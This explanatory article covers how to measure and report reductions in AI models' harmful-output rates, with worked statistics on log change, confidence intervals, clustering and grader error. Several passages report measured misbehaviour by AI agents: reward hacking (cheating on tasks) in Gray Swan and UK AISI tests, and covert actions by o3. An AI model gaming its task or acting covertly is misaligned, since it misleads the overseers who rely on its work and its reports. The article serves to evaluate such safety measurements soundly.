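Percent change is also a natural way to describe a safeguard. If a filter blocks some of a model's replies and the harmful-output rate falls from 0.4% to 0.1%, the filter has stopped three quarters of the harmful outputs that would otherwise have reached users. Huitfeldt interprets the relative reduction from the polio vaccine the same way, as the share of would-be polio cases that the vaccine prevents, provided that it never causes polio.

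A filter that only blocks replies can't turn a safe reply into a harmful one, but retraining a model might. If the old model gave 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts and the retrained one gives 1 on the same prompts, retraining may have made three of the four harmful replies safe, or it may have made all four safe and a previously safe reply harmful. The reduction is 75% either way. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to compare the replies prompt by prompt.

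A ratio may also carry over from one setting to another. If the filter always stops three quarters of harmful outputs, a developer can predict that it would cut a rate of 40% to 10% and a rate of 0.4% to 0.1%. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) sets out when such a prediction works in medicine, under what it calls strong assumptions. The treatment must never cause the harm, it must work in a similar share of people in the group studied and the group the prediction is for, and whether it works in a given person must be independent of that person's baseline risk.

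For a filter, the equivalent assumption is that harmful outputs are about equally easy to catch in both settings. This assumption could easily fail when the baseline is near zero. If a well-trained model already refuses the obvious requests, the few harmful outputs left may be disguised ones that a filter is also likely to miss. A filter that removed 75% of harmful outputs from a less well-trained model might remove a far smaller share from this one.

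Percent change is most useful when it describes a fall in a single category from a known baseline above zero and appears with the rate before or after the fall. The UK Statistics Authority's *Statistical guidance on crime* (2015) asks writers who report a change to say what the figure fell from or to. One rate is usually enough, since a reader who sees "down 75%, to 0.1%" can divide 0.1% by 0.25 to get the baseline of 0.4%. A fall to zero is the exception, because "down 100%, to zero" could describe a fall from 40% or from 0.01%, so the developer has to give the earlier rate.

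## What does log change repair, and where does it fail?

Log change, the natural logarithm of the rate ratio, fixes two of percent change's faults. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a fall back to 0.1% have log changes of +0.693 and −0.693, which add to zero. Log changes over several steps also add up to the log change over the whole period.

However, log change is undefined more often than percent change, because it requires both rates to be above zero, not just the baseline. It therefore can't be calculated when the new rate is zero, which is the result a developer trying to eliminate harmful outputs hopes for.

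### Why the natural logarithm?

Tornqvist and colleagues begin with four conditions for a measure of relative change from an old value x to a new value y, both above zero. The measure must be zero only when the values are equal. It must be positive for a rise and negative for a fall. It must be continuous and, for a fixed x, increase with y. It must not depend on the unit of measurement, so it depends only on the ratio y/x and can be written H(y/x).

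Many formulas meet these conditions. Tornqvist and colleagues list ten, including percent change, for which H(r) = r − 1. To choose among them, they add two requirements. The measure must be additive, meaning that if a quantity changes from x to y and then to z, H(z/x) = H(y/x) + H(z/y). It must also be "normed", meaning that H(r) nearly equals r − 1 for very small changes. Only the natural logarithm meets both, as the following steps show.

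1. Let p = y/x and q = z/y. Then z/x = pq, so additivity means that H(pq) = H(p) + H(q).
2. Suppose the value returns to its start, so z = x and q = 1/p. Then H(p) + H(1/p) = H(1) = 0. Any additive measure therefore gives a change and its reversal the same size with opposite signs.
3. Define g(u) = H(e^u). Additivity now means that g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v). It follows that g(2) = 2g(1), g(1/2) = g(1)/2 and, in the same way, g(u) = u × g(1) for every fraction u. Because H is continuous, this also holds for every number between the fractions.
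4. Writing c for g(1), we get H(p) = c × ln(p). The constant c is positive because H increases with p.
5. The slope of c × ln(p) at p = 1 is c, and the slope of percent change is 1. A normed measure must match it, so c = 1 and H(p) = ln(p).

Other values of c give the same scale in different units. For example, the decibel is a multiple of the log change in power, and doubling the power of a sound adds about 3 decibels.

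Percent change fails the additivity requirement because pq − 1 = (p − 1) + (q − 1) + (p − 1)(q − 1). The product term is tiny when both changes are small, so two successive 5% increases make 10.25%, close to the 10% most people expect. For large changes, such as two successive 50% reductions, the product term is substantial. It adds 25 percentage points to the −100% sum, so the true change is −75%.

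A measure can treat rises and falls alike without being additive. In *What is a percentage difference?* (2017), Cole and Altman describe a percentage difference that divides by the mean of the two numbers. With this formula, a fall from 0.4% to 0.2% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% are each −66.7%, but the whole fall from 0.4% to 0.1% is −120%. The formula still gives an answer when one of the rates is zero, but that answer is always 200% or −200%, so a rise from 0% to 0.1% looks the same as a rise from 0% to 40%.

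The proof shows that log change is the only measure with these properties, but a safety report may not need them. A developer who announces one reduction from one known baseline has no successive changes to add together, and most readers will find "down 75%, to 0.1%" easier to understand than a log change of −1.386.

### Adding up safeguards

Additivity is more useful when a model has several safeguards. Suppose one halves the harmful-output rate and another removes 90% of the rest. Adding the percentages gives an impossible reduction of 140%. The log changes are −0.693 and −2.303, which add up to −2.996. Since e^−2.996 is 0.05, the two safeguards together leave 5% of the harmful outputs, a reduction of 95%.

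This calculation requires the tester to measure the 90% on outputs that got past the other safeguard. Developers may instead test each safeguard separately on the unprotected model. If one filter stops 500 of 1,000 harmful outputs and another stops 900 of the same set, the combined result depends on how much they overlap. If the stronger filter catches everything the weaker one does, 100 harmful outputs remain. If the weaker filter catches everything the stronger one misses, none remain. The sum of −2.996 is correct only if the weaker filter catches half of what the stronger one misses, which leaves 50. Two filters that look for the same obvious signs of harm will probably leave more than 50.

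Because log changes add, they also make it easier to compare several models. On Anthropic's website, the harmful-output rates were 1.46% for Opus 5, 0.80% for Sonnet 5 and 0.47% for Fable 5.1. The percent changes from each model to the next are −45% and −41%, which add up to −86%, but the change from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 is −68%. The log changes are −0.602 and −0.532, and their sum, −1.134, is the log change from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1.

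Log change also separates large reductions that look alike as percentages. Reductions of 99% and 99.9% are log changes of −4.605 and −6.908. They differ by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, because a 99.9% reduction leaves a tenth as many harmful outputs as a 99% reduction.

### Log reduction in disinfection

Microbiologists have long used a version of log change to measure how well a disinfectant works. *The log reduction (LR) measure of disinfectant efficacy* (2010), from the Center for Biofilm Engineering, defines log reduction as the base-10 logarithm of the number of live microbes without treatment divided by the number with treatment. If an untreated glass disk holds 10 million live cells and a treated one holds 100,000, the log reduction is 7 − 5 = 2, and the disinfectant has killed 99% of the cells. Each increase of 1 in log reduction means a tenth as many survivors.

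A log reduction is the log change divided by 2.303, without the minus sign. OpenAI reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, which is a log change of −3.48, or a log reduction of about 1.5.

Water regulators add log reductions across treatment steps. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) requires plants that treat surface water to achieve a 3-log (99.9%) reduction in the parasite Giardia. Under TCEQ's *Public Water System* (2019), a plant with a standard clarifying and filtering process gets credit for 2.5 logs, so its disinfectant has to supply the other 0.5. In percentages, clarifying and filtering remove about 99.7% and the disinfectant must kill about 68% of the rest, which is much harder to check in one's head.

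TCEQ also bases the required reduction on the baseline. For the parasite Cryptosporidium, a treatment plant needs a 2-log reduction if its source water has fewer than 0.075 oocysts (the parasite's egg-like form) per litre, and a 5.5-log reduction if the water has 3 or more. A log reduction alone doesn't show how many parasites remain, so it can't show whether the treated water is safe to drink. Likewise, a log reduction in harmful outputs doesn't show how many remain, so it can't show whether a model is safe to use.

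TCEQ also discounts test results. When a plant uses a single bag or cartridge filter, the regulator subtracts 1 from the log reduction the filter achieved in testing, in effect assuming that ten times as many parasites will get through in practice. Performance varies with water quality and plant operation. For this reason, *Systematic Review of Microorganism Removal Performance* (2025), which compiles log reductions to help revise the World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines, calls for standardized reporting in lab and field studies.

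Disinfectant tests have an advantage over most tests of AI models because they start with an enormous number of microbes. In the Center for Biofilm Engineering's worked example, the untreated disks held 6 to 8 million live cells and the treated disks held 1,000 to 2,000, for a log reduction of 3.72. If an old AI model gave 4 harmful outputs and the new model answers the same number of prompts, the largest log reduction the test can show is 0.6, which occurs when the new model gives 1 harmful output. If the new model gives none, the log reduction is undefined.

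### What happens at zero

As the new rate approaches zero, percent change settles towards −100%, but log change keeps falling without limit.

| Baseline rate | New rate | Percent change | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.1% | −75% | −1.386 |
| 0.4% | 0.01% | −97.5% | −3.689 |
| 0.4% | 0.001% | −99.75% | −5.991 |
| 0.4% | 0% | −100% | minus infinity |
| 0% | 0.1% | undefined | plus infinity |
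| 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined |

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the infinities in the table are limits. Tornqvist and colleagues define their measures only for values above zero, although a table in their paper lists minus infinity beside −100 for a ratio of zero. Counts of harmful outputs in safety tests are often zero, unlike the prices, exchange rates and exports in their examples.

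Treating the infinity as a literal measure of improvement would lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose one developer cuts harmful outputs from 400 to 1 in a test of 1,000 prompts, a log change of −5.991, and another cuts them from 1 to 0. The second developer's improvement would be infinitely larger, although it might come from one lucky reply. If the second developer averaged log changes across twenty categories of harm, a single category where harmful outputs fell to zero would make the average minus infinity, whatever happened in the other nineteen.

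Researchers who estimate the probability of very rare outputs have run into the same problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for predicting how often small language models produce a particular token (a word or part of a word). They used about 4 billion random inputs to measure the tokens' true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

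Wu and Hilton scored a prediction q against the true probability p using the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the two. They wanted a score that works across very different probabilities. If the true probability is 10^−100 and the prediction is 10^−10, the squared error is almost zero, even though the prediction is 10^90 times too high. But many of the methods predicted exactly zero, where the formula is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's predictions with a fitted curve before scoring them.

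In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They compare several scoring formulas. Squared error is defined at zero but doesn't treat relative errors alike at different probabilities. The squared difference of logarithms does treat them alike but is undefined at zero. Their own formula includes a small constant that keeps the score finite at zero, so it treats relative errors only approximately alike. Adding a constant to harmful-output rates before taking logarithms involves the same compromise.

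### Small errors in small rates

Log change can be unreliable even when both rates are above zero. If a rate p is wrong by a small amount d, its logarithm is wrong by ln(1 + d/p), or about d/p. An error of 0.01 percentage points shifts the logarithm of a 10% rate by about 0.001, and the logarithm of a 0.1% rate by about 0.1.

An error in either rate moves log change less than percent change when the rate rises, and more when it falls. If r is the new rate divided by the old, percent change as a decimal is r − 1, which has a slope of 1, while log change is ln(r), which has a slope of 1/r. That slope is below 1 when the rate rises, because r is above 1, and above 1 when the rate falls.

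| True change | Change with the error | Percent change | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.11% | 0.009% to 0.11% | +1,000% becomes +1,122% | +2.398 becomes +2.503 |
| 40% to 0.1% | 40% to 0.2% | −99.75% becomes −99.5% | −5.991 becomes −5.298 |

In the bottom row, a grader marks one more reply per 1,000 as harmful, which doubles the new rate. Percent change hardly moves, but log change moves by 0.693. Which measure is better depends on the question, because the extra reply matters little for the share of the original harmful outputs that is gone but does matter for how many users will still get a harmful answer.

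Log change also doesn't remove the low base effect. A rise of 0.1 percentage points gives a log change of 0.01 from a baseline of 10% and 2.398 from a baseline of 0.01%. The second log change is about 240 times the first, while the second percent change is 1,000 times the first.

### Averaging log changes

In the hate speech and weapons example, the log changes are −0.693 and +1.099. Their mean is +0.203, which corresponds to a 22% rise, the same as the geometric mean gives, although total harmful outputs fell by about half.

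Reversing the comparison changes only the sign of the log average. Going from the new model back to the old one gives −0.203, so the average no longer implies that each model is worse than the other. But the resulting ranking is wrong if every harmful output counts the same.

The Center for Biofilm Engineering warns that the mean of the logarithms is smaller than the logarithm of the mean unless all the values are equal. It still recommends averaging the logarithms, because this better represents a typical disk. The disks are repeats of one experiment, so it makes sense to weight them equally. But hate speech and weapons are different problems, so a developer would need a reason to give them the same weight.

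If the goal is to describe the total, there is a correct set of weights. Tornqvist and colleagues use the logarithmic mean of two unequal numbers, L(x, y) = (y − x) / ln(y/x), which always lies between them. By this definition, the absolute change in each category equals its logarithmic mean times its log change. Adding these products and dividing by the logarithmic mean of the old and new totals gives the log change of the total. In the example, hate speech gets a weight of 0.992 and weapons 0.006, and the result is −0.681, the log change from 401 harmful outputs to 203. A developer with those counts could get the same result more easily by adding them up and taking the log change of the total.

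### Reading a log change as a percentage

Many people find logarithms hard to interpret. In *Sympercents*, Cole (2000) argues that readers don't need to convert natural logarithms back to ordinary numbers. Multiplying a difference of natural logarithms by 100 gives a percentage difference that is the same size whichever value is the baseline, which Cole calls a "sympercent". It is exactly the difference between the two original values as a percentage of their logarithmic mean. Tornqvist and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar measure for economics, called the "log-percentage".

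Cole and Altman illustrate the idea in *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms* (2017) with the average heights of British adults, 177.3 cm for men and 163.6 cm for women. Men are 8.4% taller than women, but women are 7.7% shorter than men. On Cole's scale, the difference is 8.04% in either direction, which is easy to understand because it lies between the two ordinary percentages.

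Log change works less well for the changes that AI developers report. A fall from 0.4% to 0.1% would be a reduction of 138.6 sympercent, and o3's fall in covert actions would be 348 sympercent. Most readers will take a reduction of more than 100% for a mistake, and a developer who left out the word "sympercent" would make a fall look larger than it was. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Mean relative error and standard relative deviation*, support Cole's approach but note that log differences and ordinary percentages diverge once two numbers differ by a factor of 2. At that point the log difference is 69%, while the ordinary percentage is either +100% or −50%.

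Cole and Altman recommend log change for continuous measurements that are always positive, such as height or the level of a substance in the blood, but harmful-output rates come from counts, which can be zero.

### Log-odds

Log change, like percent change, depends on whether the developer counts harmful or harmless outputs. If the harmful-output rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the log change is −2.303 for harmful outputs but +0.009 for harmless ones.

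A change in log-odds is the same size whether it is measured for harmful or harmless outputs. The odds of a harmful output are the harmful-output rate p divided by the harmless rate, 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Swapping harmful and harmless inverts the fraction, which only changes the sign of the log-odds. When the harmful-output rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the log-odds of a harmful output change by −2.312 and those of a harmless output by +2.312.

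The change in log-odds equals the log change in the harmful rate minus the log change in the harmless rate. When the harmful rate is low, the harmless rate barely changes, so the change in log-odds is close to the log change in the harmful rate.

| Fall in the harmful-output rate | Log change, harmful outputs | Log change, harmless outputs | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% to 0.1% | −1.386 | +0.003 | −1.389 |
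| 1% to 0.1% | −2.303 | +0.009 | −2.312 |
| 40% to 10% | −1.386 | +0.405 | −1.792 |
| 50% to 30% | −0.511 | +0.336 | −0.847 |

The last row matches an example by Chatfield and colleagues, in which 50 of 100 patients have a bad outcome with standard care and 30 of 100 do with a new treatment. They suggest describing the change in log-odds as a relative difference in odds of −85%. Readers could easily mistake this for the fall in the rate, which is only 40%.

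The base-10 log-odds of a probability near 1 roughly equal the number of nines in it. For example, the log-odds of 0.9999 are about 4, and those of the corresponding risk, 0.0001, are about −4. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a LessWrong post, uses log-odds to compare safety standards across industries because numbers such as 0.9999 are hard to read.

Log-odds treat successful and failed attacks symmetrically, which is not always desirable in a safety test. A fall in attack success rate from 99.9% to 99% changes the log-odds by −2.312, the same as a fall from 1% to 0.1%. In the first case, the failure rate has risen tenfold, but attackers still succeed almost every time. Log-odds also have no finite value at 0% or 100%, so a developer whose new model gave no harmful outputs cannot calculate a finite change.

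### Combining absolute and relative change

Neither percent change nor log change shows how large the rates were. Brauen, Erpf and Wasem (2020), in *On Absolute and Relative Change*, propose measures that reflect both the ratio and the size of the difference. They relax Tornqvist and colleagues' condition about units, requiring only that a change of unit not affect how many times larger one change is than another. They also require that, for a fixed old value x, the measure be a linear function of the new value y. Apart from a constant multiplier, the only formula that fits is (y − x) / x^λ, where the user chooses λ. Setting λ to 0 gives absolute change, and setting it to 1 gives percent change as a decimal.

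The main example is a company with five sales channels. One grew from 10 units to 20, a gain of 100% but only 10 units. Another grew from 500 to 570, a gain of 70 units but only 14%. With λ = 1/2, these two score about the same, 3.16 and 3.13. The highest score, 6.15, goes to a channel that grew from 80 to 135, although it had neither the largest absolute gain nor the largest relative gain.

This formula isn't additive, so Brauen and colleagues also derive a version that is. It divides each tiny part of the change by the value at that point, raised to the power λ, and adds up the results, rather than dividing the whole change by the old value. With λ = 1 the result is log change, and with λ = 1/2 it is 2(√y − √x). They define both formulas for positive values only, but the square-root version also gives sensible answers at zero.

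| Harmful outputs per 1,000 prompts | Log change | 2(√y − √x) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | −1.386 | −2 |
| 400 to 100 | −1.386 | −20 |
| 4 to 0 | minus infinity | −4 |
| 0 to 4 | plus infinity | +4 |

Unlike log change, the square-root measure distinguishes a small problem from a large one and stays finite when a rate reaches zero. In the hate speech and weapons example, the scores are −11.7 and +1.5, so their mean correctly shows a fall. Like log change, the measure adds up over successive steps and gives the same size for a change and its reversal.

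Its weakness is that the scores have no plain meaning. A fall from 4 to 1 per 1,000 scores −2, but the same fall scores −0.63 if the developer enters the rates as percentages. Only comparisons between scores stay the same. The choice of λ is also open to dispute. Brauen and colleagues favour 1/2 because doubling the absolute change then has the same effect as doubling the relative change, but they say the choice depends heavily on context. A developer who could pick λ after seeing the results would have one more way to make them look good. Publishing the two rates gives readers the same information in a form they already understand.

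### When log change is the safer choice

Let p0 be the baseline rate and p1 the new rate, and let d0 and d1 be the likely errors in them. Log change is a safe measure of a relative change if it meets these conditions:

- Both p0 and p1 are above zero.
- The errors are small compared with the rates, so that d0/p0 + d1/p1 is much smaller than the size of ln(p1/p0).
- Any changes that the developer adds together form a chain, in which each step starts from the rate where the last one ended.

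When these conditions hold, log change is safer than percent change for combining several steps, comparing two models when neither is the obvious baseline, and describing rises from a low rate. Percent change is steadier for a single fall from a well-measured baseline to a rate near zero.

Anthropic's website figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 meet the conditions. The margins of error are 0.14 points on a rate of 1.46% and 0.08 points on a rate of 0.47%, so the relative errors add up to about 0.27, well below the log change of 1.13. Anthropic's child-safety result, a rise from zero to 0.10%, fails the first condition.

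A further fall in o3's covert actions from 0.4% to 0.2% would be a borderline case. If OpenAI rounded both rates to one decimal place, each could be off by up to 0.05 percentage points, and the relative errors would add up to 0.375, more than half the size of the log change (−0.693). The true log change in the test could be anywhere from −0.34 to −1.10, which is a reduction of 29% to 67%, so switching back to percent change would not make the result more certain.

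## How uncertain is a reduction based on a few harmful outputs?

When a test records only a few harmful outputs, chance usually adds far more error than rounding does. A model that gives 4 harmful outputs on one set of 1,000 prompts could easily give 2 or 6 on another set of the same kind. A developer who measures a drop from 4 to 1 therefore needs to know how large a drop could occur by chance.

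### The standard error of a log change

The usual calculation starts from the log change. Suppose the old model gives *a* harmful outputs in *n* prompts, the new model gives *b* in *m* prompts, and results are independent across prompts. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, follows in four steps.

1. If the old model's true rate is p, its measured rate, a/n, has a variance (the square of the standard error) of p(1 − p)/n.
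2. A small error d in the measured rate shifts its logarithm by about d/p. The variance of ln(a/n) is therefore about p(1 − p)/n divided by p², which simplifies to 1/(np) − 1/n.
3. The tester doesn't know np, the expected number of harmful outputs, but can put the observed number, a, in its place. This gives 1/a − 1/n.
4. By the same reasoning, the variance of ln(b/m) is about 1/b − 1/m. The log change is the difference between the two logarithms, and the variances of independent estimates add up, so its standard error is √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m).

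When harmful outputs are rare, 1/n and 1/m are negligible and the standard error is close to √(1/a + 1/b). More prompts reduce it only by producing more harmful outputs to count. The smaller count contributes most to the standard error. If the new model gives 1 harmful output, the standard error is at least about 1, whether the old model gave 4 or 400.

A 95% confidence interval is the log change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a fall from 4 to 1 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.25 − 0.001 + 1 − 0.001), or 1.117. The log change is −1.386 ± 2.190, so the interval runs from −3.576 to +0.803. Raising e to those powers gives rate ratios of 0.028 and 2.23, or a 97% reduction and a 123% increase.

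| Harmful outputs | Prompts per model | Measured reduction | Standard error of log change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1,000 | 75% | 1.117 | 97% reduction to 123% increase |
| 40 to 10 | 10,000 | 75% | 0.353 | 50% to 87% reduction |
| 400 to 100 | 100,000 | 75% | 0.112 | 69% to 80% reduction |

With a hundred times as many prompts, the standard error is a tenth as large.

An exact test of the top row leads to the same conclusion without the approximations. If the two models are equally safe and answer equally many prompts, each of the five harmful outputs is as likely to come from one model as from the other, like five tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1, in either direction, is 12 in 32, or 0.375. This is the p-value, and most researchers want it below 0.05 before they rule out luck.

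With only 4 harmful outputs at baseline, even a fall to zero can't meet that standard, because its p-value is 0.125. The baseline needs at least 6 harmful outputs for a fall to zero to meet it. This doesn't show that the two models are equally safe. A 75% reduction is still the best single estimate from these data, but they are also consistent with a modest increase.

### What the logarithm adds

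Calculating the interval directly on the rate ratio, without taking logarithms first, gives a misleading result. The standard error of the ratio is about 0.25 × 1.117, or 0.279, so the interval is 0.25 ± 0.547, from −0.297 to 0.797. The lower end is impossible because it would be a reduction of 130%. The upper end is more misleading because a 20% reduction looks plausible. A reader would conclude that the model had improved, although the coin-toss test shows that luck could easily explain the result.

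Calculating the confidence interval for a rate ratio on a log scale corrects both its upper and lower limits. When counts are small, the chance errors in the ratio are lopsided, but they are more even on a log scale. Converting the limits back always gives positive ratios.

Using the logarithm doesn't make the estimate more precise, though. When harmful outputs fall from 400 to 100, the direct method gives a range of 70% to 80% for the reduction, almost the same as the log method, because the choice of scale hardly matters with counts that large.

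### When the counts are too small for the formula

The formula for the standard error treats the logarithm as a straight line near the measured rate, which works only when the chance error is small compared with the rate. It also uses the observed count in place of the expected one. With a single harmful output, the standard error of the rate is as large as the rate, so both approximations are poor. The formula is undefined when the count is zero.

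Two common replacements are the exact interval and the score interval. The exact interval applies the coin-toss test to each possible rate ratio r. If r is the true ratio, each harmful output has a probability of r/(1 + r) of coming from the new model, and the interval contains every r for which a split as extreme as the observed one wouldn't be too surprising. The score interval also tests each r, but it compares the difference between b and r × a with the standard error that difference would have if r were the true ratio. For rare outputs and equal numbers of prompts, it contains every r for which (b − ra)² is at most 1.96² × r(a + b).

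| Method | 95% interval for a fall from 4 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Standard error of the log change | 97% reduction to 123% increase |
| Exact | 99.5% reduction to 153% increase |
| Score | 96% reduction to 66% increase |

Exact intervals are wider because they guarantee at least 95% coverage, while the coverage of score intervals is only about 95% and sometimes falls slightly short. When harmful outputs fall from 40 to 10, the three methods agree to within about two percentage points, so the choice of method matters only when at least one count is very small.

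Another popular method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the test's own results and measures how much the answer varies. It doesn't help here because if the new model gave 1 harmful output in 1,000 prompts, about 37% of the samples will contain no harmful outputs, and the log change in those samples is minus infinity.

Researchers have argued about how many test questions the standard formulas for error bars need. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to publish standard errors based on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that these error bars are usually far too narrow on small, specialized tests.

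Even a few thousand prompts may not be enough when harmful outputs are rare, because the number of harmful outputs matters more than the number of prompts. For 1 harmful output in 1,000 prompts, the ordinary 95% interval is 0.1% ± 0.196 points, which includes impossible negative rates. The exact interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. Anthropic's child-safety result for Fable 5.1, 0.10% ± 0.15 points, also includes negative rates.

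One remedy is to withhold a statistic when it depends on too few events. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model reads, such as an email. Biswas measured the share of attacks each detector missed and the "severity" of those misses, meaning how sure the detector was that the missed attacks were harmless. When a detector missed fewer than ten attacks, Biswas published neither the severity nor its interval.

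A developer could adopt a similar rule for percentage reductions, but it should apply only to the baseline count, as the ONS's rule for crime figures does. Suppose harmful outputs fall from 400 to 3 in 1,000 prompts. A rule that required at least ten harmful outputs from each model would suppress this result, even though the 95% interval for the reduction is 97.7% to 99.8%.

### Repeated and related prompts

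The calculations so far treat every prompt as separate evidence. But developers usually give both models the same prompts, and a prompt that gets a harmful output from one model is more likely to get one from the other. If c is the number of prompts on which both models gave a harmful output, the standard error of the log change becomes √((a + b − 2c)/(ab)). The standard error shrinks as c grows, because the comparison depends less on which prompts the tester chose.

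If the new model's one harmful output came from a prompt that also produced a harmful output from the old model, c is 1 and the standard error falls from 1.117 to 0.866. The interval still runs from a 95% reduction to a 36% increase. McNemar's exact test for paired results uses only the prompts on which the models differ. Here the new model did better on three prompts and worse on none, which gives a p-value of 0.25. If its harmful output had instead come from a fifth prompt, it would have done better on four and worse on one, and the p-value would be 0.375 again.

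Reusing prompts within a single model, by contrast, increases the uncertainty. Asking 100 prompts ten times each produces 1,000 replies, but they contain less information than replies to 1,000 different prompts. Four harmful replies might all come from one prompt that the model handles badly. If each prompt gets k replies and the correlation between two replies to the same prompt is ρ, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent replies. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large, so the 1,000 replies give about as much precision as 182 independent ones.

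The same applies to groups of prompts that share a scenario, a document or a template, which statisticians call clusters. Miller found that, on popular tests, standard errors that allow for clusters can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. If the standard error for the fall from 400 to 100 were three times as large, the interval for the reduction would widen from 69–80% to about 52–87%.

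Clustering can make even a very large test less precise than it looks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, lists 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million public red-teaming attempts, or 2.8%. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.01 percentage points. But they probably aren't independent, because the breaks came from only 1,179 people, an average of 133 each, and someone who finds a trick that works will probably use it again.

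### How many runs does a comparison need?

Gray Swan's December 2026 results on cheating by AI agents show how few events can account for the difference between well-behaved models. The test measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job as intended. Each model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so Astra's was 80% lower.

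The number of independent runs that each model needs is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

where p0 and p1 are the true rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% standard for ruling out luck, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of meeting it. For rates of 4.1% and 0.8%, the answer is about 340 runs per model, in which one model would cheat about 14 times and the other about 3 times.

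Gray Swan probably had less information than that. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the 25 scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Fable 5.2's score of 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios presumably have several variants. Faisal doesn't give the total number of runs.

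A published confidence interval gives a better idea of the test's precision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its interval as 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. A test with that many independent runs per model would detect a difference between true rates of 4.1% and 0.8% only about 43% of the time.

Astra's 0.8% is just below Opus 5.5's interval, but that isn't enough to show that the true rates differ, because Astra's rate is uncertain too. In 140 runs, 0.8% is about one run with cheating, and the exact interval for 1 in 140 is 0.02% to 3.9%.

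The runs are also clustered by scenario. With 25 scenarios, an agent that cheats every time in one of them and never in the others scores 4%, so a single scenario could account for almost the whole gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra. Finding out whether one agent cheats more in general would require new scenarios, because more runs of the same one would only give a more precise estimate of how often each agent cheats there.

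The tracker's larger differences are much more reliable. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, far too many to be chance variation around a true rate of 0.8%. But GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%, close to Astra's 0.8%. If those were the true rates, it would take about 16,400 independent runs of each model to tell them apart, so their order in the ranking means very little.

Readers can do these calculations themselves if a report gives the number of runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, so the counts must be 67 and 43. Claude's rate was 36% lower, with an interval of 8% to 55% if the runs were independent. The rate rose from 11.4% for GPT-5.5 to 12.6% for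 GPT-5.6 Sol, but the interval for that change runs from a 21% fall to a 57% rise.

For the running example of 0.4% and 0.1%, the formula gives about 4,350 prompts per model. A developer can do this calculation with guessed rates before testing, to avoid running a test too small to detect the reduction.

### Choosing the comparison after seeing the results

A confidence interval is also valid only if the tester would have reported the comparison regardless of the results. Developers tend to work on the areas where a model did worst, and those results are often partly due to chance.

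Suppose a model has a true harmful-output rate of 0.2% in each of twenty categories, and a tester runs 1,000 prompts in each. Each category will produce 2 harmful outputs on average, but the highest of the twenty counts will average about 5. If the developer picks the category with the highest count, changes nothing and tests it again with new prompts, the expected count is 2, so the harmful-output rate appears to have fallen by 60%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The developer can avoid it by using the first test only to choose the category and a second test of the old model to set the baseline.

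A test set like OpenAI's, built around existing models' failures, can have the same bias. Such prompts are useful for finding remaining problems, but an existing model will tend to do worse on them than an equally safe new model whose failures didn't influence which prompts were chosen.

Choosing the best of several new versions causes a similar error. Suppose a model gives an average of 4 harmful outputs per 1,000 prompts, and a developer tries twenty fixes, none of which works, testing each on 1,000 prompts. If the results vary independently, there is about an 85% chance that at least one version will give no more than 1 harmful output. If the developer reported only that version, its fix would appear to reduce harmful outputs by 75% or more. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of prompts would expose the mistake.

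### Errors by the grader

Even with millions of independent prompts, the measured reduction can be wrong if the grader makes mistakes. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. If the true harmful-output rate is p, the measured rate is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When harmful replies are rare, even a small false-positive rate f can produce more false alarms than there are harmful replies. Suppose the true rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the grader catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The measured rate then falls from 0.600% to 0.510%, a reduction of 15% instead of the true 90%.

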